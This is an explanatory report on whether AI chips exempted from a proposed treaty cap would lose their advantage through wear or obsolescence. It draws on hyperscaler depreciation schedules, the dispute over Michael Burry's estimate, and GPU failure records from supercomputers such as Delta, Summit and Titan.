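# Ageing and obsolescence of AI chips exempted from a treaty cap

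## What are grandfathered AI chips, and how could their advantage expire?

Grandfathered AI chips are AI processors that their owners acquired before a legal limit took effect and may keep despite it. The idea comes up in discussions of proposed treaties to slow or halt AI development, many of which would work by controlling chips. A limit that exempts existing chips favours incumbents, the countries or companies with large stocks when the limit starts, over latecomers with few or none. This advantage may be temporary, because chips age. Lawyers call the end of an exemption its sunset, whether it comes on a date set in the rules or because the exempted things wear out or lose their value. It is disputed whether grandfathered chips would have a sunset through wear or loss of value.

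No cap on AI chips is in force as of December 2026. The newest American rule governs who may buy chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Recent US–China diplomacy has produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

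### Chips and computing power

An AI chip, or accelerator, does many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, called inference, means passing a user's request through those numbers. Most of the arithmetic in both jobs can be done in parallel, so AI chips do it far more effectively than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples of AI chips.

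People in the field measure computing power, or "compute", in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defines FLOP, or floating-point operations, as the number of calculations that go into a training run, and FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, as the speed of the hardware.

More compute lets a company do larger training runs, run more experiments and serve more users. The compute behind the top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, according to a figure cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving about a billion users and doing research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

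Chips differ in speed, so a treaty would need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. The unit is rough because it relies on specifications on paper and leaves out memory, which also matters in training. It also leaves out electricity use, so two data centres with the same number of H100-equivalents can have very different power bills if one is full of older chips.

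A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world total had passed 15 million by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and has grown since. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A treaty that grandfathered the stock at the end of 2025 would have left most of it with these five companies.

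### What a treaty could limit

A production cap limits how many new chips, or how much new capacity, manufacturers may make in a period. Al Ramiah and colleagues list production quotas among their tools for pausing AI development. The cap can be zero. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a full halt to new accelerators for data centres that train AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats a general halt as a worst-case measure, for use if chip tracking fails.

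A production cap limits how many chips are made each year, so it changes the total number in use only slowly. If the cap allows factories to make two million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts six years, the world's total will eventually settle at twelve million, whatever it was at the start. For the first several years, though, most of the total will be chips made before the cap.

A stock cap limits the total capacity that a holder, or the whole world, may have at one time. A holder at the limit can add a chip only by giving one up. Grandfathering under a stock cap would mean letting a holder who is already above the limit stay there.

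The third kind of limit applies to training runs rather than the number of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft so far, and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Its limits on annual chip production are optional.

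A limit on training runs does little to even out differences in how many chips each owner has. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. On the same assumptions, a million H100s would need about 17 minutes, ignoring the difficulty of coordinating so many chips on one job. Under such a treaty, the owner of the million chips could not lawfully train a bigger model than anyone else, but could serve far more users. If the treaty collapsed, that owner could pull ahead very quickly.

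### Why existing chips would probably be exempt

A treaty can require countries to give up equipment they already have. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. For chips, they chose a milder approach, allowing "existing chips to keep existing" under inspection.

One reason to exempt existing chips is that they are useful. People rely on today's AI models, and the drafters consider it safe to keep running them. Another is that letting countries keep chips gives them a reason to join, an argument made in the notes to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a closely related draft treaty on the website of a book about superintelligence. Third, Scher and colleagues regard the United States and China as indispensable parties whose strategic interests the treaty must accommodate,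 and it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to give up its largest companies' data centres. Confiscation would also be expensive. The drafters expect that the American government might have to use its power to take property and pay compensation even to move privately owned chips into monitored sites.

The argument against an exemption is that a country with a large stock of chips might be able to build a dangerous system quickly if it left the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the chips and the factories were gone, which would give others time to intervene. They accept the shorter warning because they expect inspection and enforcement to be sufficient, but concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

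"Exempt" here means exempt from the limit on the number of chips. Under the draft, owners would still have to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and open it to monitoring, and governments would have to register those chips within 120 days.

### How one chip can age several times

A chip can stop being an advantage in three ways. Its physical life ends when it breaks and cannot be repaired. Its economic life ends when it costs more to run than it earns. It becomes obsolete when newer chips outclass it, which lowers its value even if it still works as well as it did when new.

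In a hypothetical example, a chip rents for $3.00 an hour in year one and costs its owner 30 cents an hour in electricity, cooling and upkeep. In year two a competitor installs a new chip that does three times the work for the same electricity. The old chip is as fast as before, but it has been outclassed, and a company racing to train the best model no longer wants it. As better chips keep arriving, the old chip's rent falls by 35 per cent a year, to $1.27 an hour in year three and 54 cents in year five. By year seven it earns 23 cents an hour and is unprofitable to run, so a sensible owner switches it off, although it might have kept working until an irreparable fault in year ten.

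The economic date can move a good deal. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a post by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar for the university's technology policy centre, describes a data centre with no spare electricity, where every old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use. In its example, if a new chip in the same slot would earn 60 cents an hour after all its costs, including its purchase price, the old chip has to earn 90 cents an hour to justify its place. The old chip's earnings drop below that in year four, even though the chip itself hasn't changed.

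A chip also reaches the end of its life in its owner's accounts. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its estimated useful life, commonly five or six years. By the end of that period its book value is zero or close to it, but the chip may still be earning money, or may have stopped long before. In late 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of stretching this period to make their profits look higher. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that the fears were overstated, partly because new software also improves the performance of old chips.

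### Two hypotheses

On one view, grandfathered chips would lose their advantage simply by ageing. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years, and argues that a newcomer with three-year-old chips, even bought at fire-sale prices, could not compete with rivals using current hardware. If that is right, the same should hold for a treaty's incumbents. A few years after the cap began, their grandfathered chips would be too old to matter, and they would depend, like everyone else, on whatever new production the treaty allowed. The premise is common in writing about AI chip controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, describes the best chips as "hard to stockpile", and Scher and colleagues remark in passing that AI chips typically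 last only a few years.

The opposing view is that chips have these short lives because better ones keep arriving, and a cap would change that. In Kshirsagar's account, an H100 nearly always loses value because customers prefer a newer chip or because a newer chip makes better use of the same electricity. Without newer chips, the rent in the example above would not fall by 35 per cent a year, and no new model would be waiting for the slot. The owner would have every reason to run the chip until it broke in year ten, and a latecomer could not catch up by buying better chips.

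Production has risen so fast that, according to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's compute even if no chip ever wore out. Old chips therefore lose importance today mostly because of the number of new ones, and a tight production cap would end that too. Better methods might even make the old chips more useful in absolute terms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year, although their draft would restrict the research behind that trend.

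Defenders of the first view can reply that chips wear out. Kshirsagar reports an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that chips under the usual AI workload last one or two years, three at most. If that were typical, a halt in production would leave data centres without working chips within a few years, whatever happened to rents. The reply relies heavily on this one estimate, because wear is the only kind of ageing that a complete halt to new chips would not affect.

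If a treaty capped chip production without halting it completely, the obsolescence of grandfathered chips would depend partly on the unit the cap used. A cap on the number of chips would let each new one be several times as powerful as the last, so grandfathered chips would keep becoming obsolete. If the cap counted H100-equivalents, making each chip more powerful would not increase the total computing power that could be produced, though new chips could still do the same work with less electricity.

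Even if grandfathered chips wear out quickly, the advantage might not end. That depends on the replacement rule, which sets whether a retired chip may be replaced and by whom. If an incumbent may replace every chip that fails, the exemption attaches to the chip's place in the data centre and can last through any number of replacements.

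## How long do chip owners' accounts say the chips last?

The large companies that own AI chips publish estimates of how long they expect to use their servers, and their auditors check that the estimates are defensible. Most now expect five or six years, well above Kshirsagar's estimate that the chips stay useful for one to three years. The companies' estimates may not carry over to a treaty, because they depend on what else the companies expect to be able to buy. If they did carry over, grandfathered chips would keep their holders ahead for two to five years longer than Kshirsagar's estimate implies.

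### How a longer life raises profit

Suppose a company pays $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, network and storage around it. The company pays the full amount at purchase, but its accounts spread the cost over the chip's useful life as a yearly expense called depreciation. Under the straight-line method, which most big owners use, this expense is the same every year.

If the chip brings in $15,000 a year after running costs, an assumed four-year life gives a yearly charge of $10,000 and a profit of $5,000. An assumed six-year life gives a yearly charge of $6,667 and a profit of $8,333, although the company has paid and received the same money. If the chip works for six years, total profit is $50,000 on either schedule, because the four-year schedule has no charge in the last two years.

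A company can also change its estimate partway through a chip's life. Sean (2026) points out in *GPU Depreciation Explained* that the company then leaves past years' charges unchanged and spreads the remaining cost over the remaining life. After two years on the four-year schedule, $20,000 of the cost remains. If the company decides that the chip will last six years in total, it spreads that $20,000 over four more years, and the yearly charge halves to $5,000. That is less than a six-year schedule would have given from the start, so a company with many half-depreciated servers gets an especially large boost to profit from lengthening their lives.

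### What the companies changed

Companies' accounts commonly used to give servers a life of three or four years, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an analysis for investors. Microsoft and Alphabet each went from four years to six in a single step. When Microsoft announced its change in July 2022, its finance chief told investors to expect about $3.7 billion more operating income in the following year, according to the Substack essay *The Useful Life Question*. Amazon reached six years in two steps, which Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* traces through the company's filings. Oracle also reached six years in two steps, according to company reports quoted in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025). Meta went from four years to five and then to 5.5, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.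 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, started from five years.

| Company | Changes in server life | Effect the company disclosed | Life in the annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 to 5 years, January 2022; 5 to 6, January 2024; 6 to 5 for a subset, January 2025 | Depreciation down $3.6bn in 2022 and $3.2bn in 2024, up $1.4bn in 2025 | 5 to 6 years (2025) |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years, July 2022 | Operating income up about $3.7bn in fiscal 2023 (forecast) | 2 to 6 years (fiscal 2026) |
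| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years, announced February 2023 | Depreciation down by billions of dollars | Generally 6 years (2025) |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years before 2025; 5.5 for most servers, January 2025 | Depreciation down $2.92bn in 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years (2025) |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years, fiscal 2023; 5 to 6, fiscal 2025 | Operating expenses down $434m in fiscal 2023 and $733m in fiscal 2025 | 6 years (fiscal 2025) |
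| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years, January 2023 | Expenses down $20m in 2023 | 6 years (2025) |

None of these companies reports a separate useful life for AI chips. Their figures cover servers in general, usually together with networking equipment, and Microsoft's range is wide enough to include almost any estimate of how long a GPU lasts. Most of the increases in useful life also came before the surge in AI spending, so the six-year convention partly reflects how long ordinary servers last. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, attributes the increases to the variety of work that ageing servers could still do, such as hosting websites and running analytics, and leaves open whether the same will be true of AI chips.

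On 1 January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers to 5.5 years. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributed the cut to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, and did not claim that the machines were breaking sooner. It had also decided, mostly in the last quarter of 2024, to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in that quarter. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its profit for 2025. Clapham found the two amounts hard to reconcile, since Amazon owns far more equipment and had made a bigger change. Part of the explanation must be that Amazon changed the life of only some of its equipment.

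No other hyperscaler appears to have followed Amazon in shortening its server lives. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (July 2026) still listed a second company doing so as something for investors to watch for. According to Sean, as of October, neither Alphabet's nor Microsoft's latest annual report stated any new change. Meta may have lengthened some of its server lives again. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that Meta has extended the life of some non-AI servers, a change described more narrowly than the one in 2025. Some smaller companies have also lengthened their schedules. Hudson Labs lists the content-delivery firm Fastly and the cloud company DigitalOcean, which both went from five years to six.

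### The dispute over Burry's estimate

Michael Burry, the investor who accused the technology companies of stretching these lives, estimated in November 2025 that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), he based this on his belief that the hardware's economic life, the time until owners replace it, is two to three years, while the companies spread its cost over four to six.

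On $100 billion of chips, cutting the assumed life from six years to three adds $16.7 billion to the annual depreciation charge, or $50 billion over three years. About $350 billion of chips, held throughout the period, would therefore produce Burry's total. That amount is plausible, since *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the four largest buyers planned about $670 billion of capital spending in 2026, though part of this goes on buildings and power. Burry's total is therefore reasonable if chips last three years, but nearly all of it disappears if they last six.

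Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates also puts the economic life at about three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports his figures, in which an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. But Brightman counts a chip as finished when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. An owner deciding whether to switch off a chip can ignore the purchase price, which is already spent. A chip that makes a loss by Brightman's measure can therefore still be well worth running, and under a treaty its owner would presumably keep running it.

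Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because of how long they have seen chips last and how heavily they use them. That is weak evidence by itself, since Burry disputes those schedules. *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since put a GPU's life at eight years or more, in October 2026. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, told shareholders that its chips and servers last five to six years. Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued at a conference on 18 November 2026 that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Software does have this effect, and it would under a chip cap too unless the treaty also restricted software research. All three men run companies that look better if chips last a long time.

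Accounting analysts give a more careful reply. Cooper argues that a useful life is a company's forecast of its own use, so two companies can assign different lives to the same server without either being wrong. A company that plans to sell its equipment early should subtract the expected resale price from the cost. If it sells the $40,000 chip after three years for $20,000, its yearly charge is $6,667, the same as for an owner who keeps the chip for six years and then scraps it. An estimate that is too long eventually leads to higher charges or to a loss when the company retires equipment early, as Amazon did. National Law Review adds that American accounting rules treat a new useful life as a changed estimate, which the company must be able to support, not as the correction of an error.

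These points answer the accusation of fraud fairly well, but they do not establish that AI chips last six years. Cooper himself thinks early depreciation charges may well be too low, though for a reason that has little to do with honesty. International accounting rules require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, as with the parts of an aircraft, but American rules do not. If $30,000 of the $40,000 is spent on a chip that lasts four years and the rest on equipment that lasts ten, separate schedules would give a first-year charge of $8,500, compared with $6,667 under a single six-year schedule.

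### Earnings that come early

Zeoli, who writes the newsletter Data Gravity, does not dispute the six-year life, but he objects to equal yearly charges because the earnings are not equal. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including the equipment around it. He assumed that it ran 70 per cent of the time, cost 40 cents an hour to operate and rented at the market rates of the day, and he used the 2026 contract rate of $2.35 an hour for years four to six. On these assumptions, half of the cash came in during the first two years.

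| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line charge | Front-loaded charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $11,429 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $9,524 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $7,619 |
| 4 | about $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,714 |
| 5 | about $12,000 | $6,667 | $3,810 |
| 6 | about $12,000 | $6,667 | $1,905 |

The last column uses the textbook sum-of-years-digits method, which divides the cost into 21 parts and charges six in the first year, five in the second, and so on down to one. Under the straight-line method, the charge equals 21 per cent of the cash the chip earns in year one and 56 per cent in year six, and reported profit on the chip falls from about $25,800 to $5,300.

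Zeoli holds that the front-loaded charge stays within a few points of the cash throughout, but his own figures fit less closely. The method does much better in year one, but it would make the profit on an ageing chip rise, from about $6,300 in year four to $10,100 in year six. American rules would allow it, since they accept any systematic and rational method, but Zeoli knows of no company in the industry that uses it.

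The timing matters mainly because growing fleets have more new chips than old ones. Zeoli calculates that 61 per cent of the chips in a fleet growing by 50 per cent a year are two years old or younger, compared with 33 per cent in a fleet of constant size. Most of the growing fleet's chips are therefore in their best-earning years, and straight-line depreciation equals only 31 per cent of the cash the fleet generates, compared with 40 per cent without growth.

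Lenders seem more cautious, at least about when they are repaid. Zeoli reports that loans secured on GPUs run for three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract to rent the chips. Yet *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders accepted six-year straight-line depreciation of its GPUs in their loan terms.

A production cap would change this pattern in two ways. In Zeoli's example, earnings come early because rents started high in the 2023 shortage and then fell. If a cap kept rents level, the cash would arrive evenly, and straight-line depreciation would suit the chips quite well. But the cap would also stop fleets from growing quickly, so reported profit margins would shrink as the chips aged, even if none broke. Owners would then have a strong reason to lengthen the chip lifetimes in their accounts, and a negotiator could easily mistake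 that for evidence that the chips were lasting longer.

### Four values for one chip

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (November 2026), the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal tried to find out how much an outsider can learn about a company's chips. He reconstructed Meta's fleet from public data and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. Meta was convenient because it does not rent computing power to others and has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have. He concludes that old chips that still work prove neither that the accounting is right nor that the investment pays off. He wants companies to publish enough for investors to test each separately.

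Rajgopal thinks much of the argument over chip lives comes from people valuing chips in different ways without saying so. After three years of a six-year life, the $40,000 chip has a book value, its cost minus the depreciation so far, of $20,000. Its value in use is the present value of what its owner expects to earn from it, which outsiders cannot see. Its exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today. Its replacement value is what it would cost to buy the same capability now, which is $10,000 if a new $40,000 chip does four times the work.

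At present the replacement value usually falls fastest, and Rajgopal notes that book values then overstate what old capacity is worth. A tight cap could reverse this. If nobody could buy a better chip, the cost of replacing the old one's output might rise above $40,000, and the exit value would probably rise too. The book value would still fall by $6,667 a year. Three years later, the accounts could show a stock of grandfathered chips as worthless even though its owners would refuse almost any offer for it. Even without a treaty, scarce B200 chips were selling for 158 per cent of their original price in October 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

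Rajgopal also separates depreciation from maintenance spending, the amount a company must spend to keep its competitive position. Brightman thinks maintenance spending accounts for about two-thirds of what the hyperscalers spend on AI equipment. This spending does not show that chips have short lives. As Rajgopal points out, fast replacement does not prove that the old chips have lost their value, and much of it is a response to rivals who are buying too. Under a production cap, those rivals would also have to stop buying new chips.

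### What a treaty negotiator can learn from a useful life

The useful lives that owners publish are moderately good evidence against the shortest estimates. Large owners see their own failure and retirement records, and they have to report a loss if they retire equipment much earlier than planned. If chips commonly wore out in two years, such losses should be appearing across the industry. Amazon is the only hyperscaler to have shortened its schedule, and it went no lower than five years. The evidence is only moderate because the figures mix AI chips with other equipment and because managers benefit from choosing long lives.

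The accounts are a much weaker guide to how long chips would last under a cap, because a useful life is a forecast of use in a market where new chips keep arriving. Amazon shortened its schedule because technology was moving faster, and a treaty that slowed the technology would remove that reason. Even today, some chips are used for longer than five or six years. According to Zeoli, Google and Microsoft have rented out some GPUs for eight or nine. The useful life also starts when a company puts equipment into service, not when the factory makes it. Hyperscalers have more than $100 billion of assets, including unfinished data centres, that they have not yet begun to depreciate, according to National Law Review.

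A treaty could let each owner keep a chip until the end of the useful life stated in the owner's accounts. For identical chips put into service in January 2025, the exemption would then end in January 2030 under Amazon's shorter schedule, in mid-2030 under Meta's and in January 2031 under Oracle's. An owner could postpone the date by lengthening its estimate of the chip's useful life. It might have good grounds to do so, because the estimate depends on how long the owner expects to use the chip, which under such a treaty would depend on when the exemption expired.

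## How often do AI chips fail, and how long do they keep running?

AI chips have frequent errors, but few fail for good in their first several years. The University of Illinois replaced fewer than 1 per cent of the recent Nvidia chips in its supercomputer each year, according to its published figures. The worst fleet with good records lost about 4 per cent a year, largely because of one defective part. Even at that rate, two-thirds of a grandfathered stock would still work after ten years if the rate did not rise as the chips aged. It might well rise, and the detailed records of large fleets stop at about seven years, partly because owners usually replace chips that still work.

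### Errors, interruptions and replacements

An error is a single malfunction, such as a 1 in the chip's memory turning into a 0. An interruption happens when an error stops the job the chip was doing. A chip needs replacing only if technicians cannot get it working again, and the annual replacement rate counts only those chips.

A memory error can end a job without making the chip unusable. AI chips store check bits alongside their data, which let them correct one wrong bit in a group but only detect two. A double-bit error therefore usually ends the job. The chip then marks the faulty row of memory and replaces it with a spare row at the next reset, which is called row remapping. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, can each remap up to 512 rows. Staff replace the chip only if remapping keeps failing.

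*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case on Delta, the University of Illinois supercomputer. In November 2024, a double-bit error on an H100 ended a job that had been running for almost 23 hours. Staff had to take the server out of use and reset the chip. The chip survived, and the server was accepting jobs again about 19 hours after the error. Resets also clear many faults outside the memory, such as a chip losing contact with the rest of its server.

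### Meta's 9 per cent

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov's article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, converts these figures into a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year, or 27 per cent over three years.

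Meta had 220 GPU-related interruptions among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or 1.34 per 100 chips. At that rate, there would be about 9 interruptions per 100 chips in a year. The replacement rate is very likely lower, because some interruptions don't mean a dead chip. The 148 GPU faults include failures of the links between chips, and a reset is often enough to fix a memory error.

There was about one GPU-related interruption per chip every eleven years. The total number of interruptions looks high because all the chips were working on one job, so a fault in any of them stopped the rest.

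Delta's records allow a rough correction. Its H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in 146 days, and staff replaced two chips because of them. If Meta replaced chips in the same proportion, its 72 memory interruptions led it to replace six chips, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of its chips a year. This estimate rests on only two replacements and leaves out chips that failed in other ways.

### Delta, Summit and two other supercomputers

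Cui and colleagues followed 448 of Delta's A100s for 895 days and 608 of its H100s for 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 serious errors, but staff replaced only four of the chips, all because they would not start up. The H100s had 1,821 serious errors and two replacements. The annual replacement rate was therefore 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s. With so few replacements, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent for the A100s and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s.

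Delta's chips have run under fairly mild conditions. Liquid cooling keeps them at around 40°C on average, and their average utilisation is 51 per cent for the A100s and 41 per cent for the H100s. The six replacements also exclude any that staff made during initial testing, when serious errors were almost ten times as frequent. This exclusion matters little for a treaty, because most grandfathered chips would have finished initial testing before the cap began.

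*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger group of 10,693 GPUs, nearly all of them A100s, on Delta and two other American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. It uses between 259 and 388 days of memory-error logs from each machine. On each, fewer than 0.53 per cent of the GPUs had a double-bit error in that time, yet the rate of double-bit errors on Polaris was more than 2,500 times the rate on Delta. Errors come in bursts, and Polaris recorded 39,144 of them on a single day. The number of affected chips is therefore a much better guide to how long chips last than the number of errors, though it can miss chips that fail permanently for other reasons, as Delta's four A100s did.

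Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 112 of these, or 0.4 per cent, had a double-bit error between January 2020 and May 2022. Thirty-three had more than one, often within a day of each other, and staff eventually removed 11 of those. The total number of failed chips must have been higher, since chips also fail from other faults. But the monthly number of double-bit errors stayed level throughout, so the memory showed no sign of wearing out, in chips up to about four years old by the end of the period.

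### Titan's corroding resistor

Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, did much worse. It ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019, and Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) report in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* that its operators had to rework them three times, twice to deal with how the GPUs were mounted and once to deal with their circuit boards. The board problem emerged in 2016, when GPUs began to fail because a resistor was corroding, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's short summary of the research, also titled *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*.

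Titan's records are unusually useful because they separate GPUs that staff moved to another slot from those they removed for good, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory explains in its description of the data. They cover more than 30,000 GPUs, so at least 11,000 must have arrived as replacements. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 by losing contact with their servers, together 22 per cent. Both are typical symptoms of the bad resistor. Many of the failures came at an age of about three and a half years, so a study of Titan's first two or three years would have greatly overstated the GPUs' reliability. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed.

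Ostrouchov and colleagues found 4,220 failures in more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, a rate of about 4 per cent a year, averaged over the old and new boards.

Survival varied greatly with a GPU's position in the machine. Fans blew cold air upwards through each cabinet, so the GPUs at the top got the warmest air, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a later statistical study of the same data, confirms that they survived less well than those at the bottom. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, gives figures read from the survival curves for the bottom third of the cabinets. More than 95 per cent of those GPUs lasted three years. At six years, survival was above 90 per cent in the best positions and above 60 per cent in the worst, even though the GPUs were the same model. Six-year survival of 90 per cent is equivalent to losing about 1.7 per cent a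 year, and 60 per cent to losing about 8 per cent a year.

Oak Ridge shut Titan down in 2019 because it was outdated. Its operations manager called it "ancient" in electronic years, although researchers were still getting good results from it, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019).

If chip production had stopped completely, Oak Ridge could not have bought 11,000 replacement GPUs. It would have had to replace a small, cheap part on thousands of boards or lose the use of working processors. A treaty would need to specify whether an old processor on a new board counts as an old chip.

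### The claim that chips last one to three years

Kshirsagar reports an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that AI chips last one or two years, and three at most, but the estimate has a weak source. In October 2024 an anonymous investor who posts on X as Tech Fund shared a screenshot of an interview with someone described as a "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov's article made the claim widely known, although he could not verify the architect's identity. Other outlets repeated it, including BGR, whose article *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* added that even lightly used GPUs last five years at most.

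Goedecke suspects that the interview came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders for interviews with investors. If so, the architect had a reason to sound confident about matters outside their expertise. Goedecke also quotes the architect's original words, which are ambiguous. The architect spoke of constant heavy use "for a year or two" and then said "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". The "year or two" seems to describe the heavy use, but Shilov reports it as the typical lifespan.

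Google rejected the claim. According to Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, a spokesperson called the comments "inaccurate" and said that Google's experience with Nvidia GPUs was in line with industry standards. Google gave no failure rate, so its denial is not strong evidence for any particular lifespan. Network World also noted that no customers had reported GPUs dying early. The claim could be true, since an H100 turns about 700 watts of electricity into heat, but it is hard to reconcile with the records. If half of all chips died within two years, the annual replacement rate would be 29 per cent. At that rate, Summit would have needed about 8,000 new V100s a year, but Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge ever bought a second set.

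Cloud companies have also kept AI chips for much longer than three years. Microsoft's cloud service stopped renting out Nvidia's K80 and P100 in 2023, about nine and seven years after Nvidia announced them, and its standard V100 machines in 2025, about eight years after Nvidia announced that chip. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization". Google began to deploy its first TPUs built for training in 2017, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), so TPUs of that age must be among them.

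These ages show that chips can last about eight years, but nobody outside the companies knows how many failed sooner. Microsoft bought some of its GPUs well after their launch, so those GPUs are newer than their launch dates suggest. Goedecke points out that Amazon might have a stock of unused A100s to replace broken ones.

The French national supercomputer Jean Zay provides better evidence about heavy use, since the anonymous architect was talking about utilisation of only 60 to 70 per cent. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Jean Zay's GPUs do intensive computing for five to six years and are in use 85 to 94 per cent of that time. The operators then move them to lighter work for several more years, and the assessment assumes a total life of ten years.

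### How many chips would be left

If a fleet loses the same share of its remaining chips every year and nobody replaces the dead ones, the proportion still working after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the annual replacement rate.

| Annual replacement rate | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 92.8% | Delta's A100s and H100s combined (0.45%) |
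| 1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 86.0% | Delta's H100s alone (0.82%) |
| 5% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 46.3% | Titan's average (about 4%) |
| 9% | 62.4% | 38.9% | 24.3% | Meta's interruptions, if each had killed a chip |

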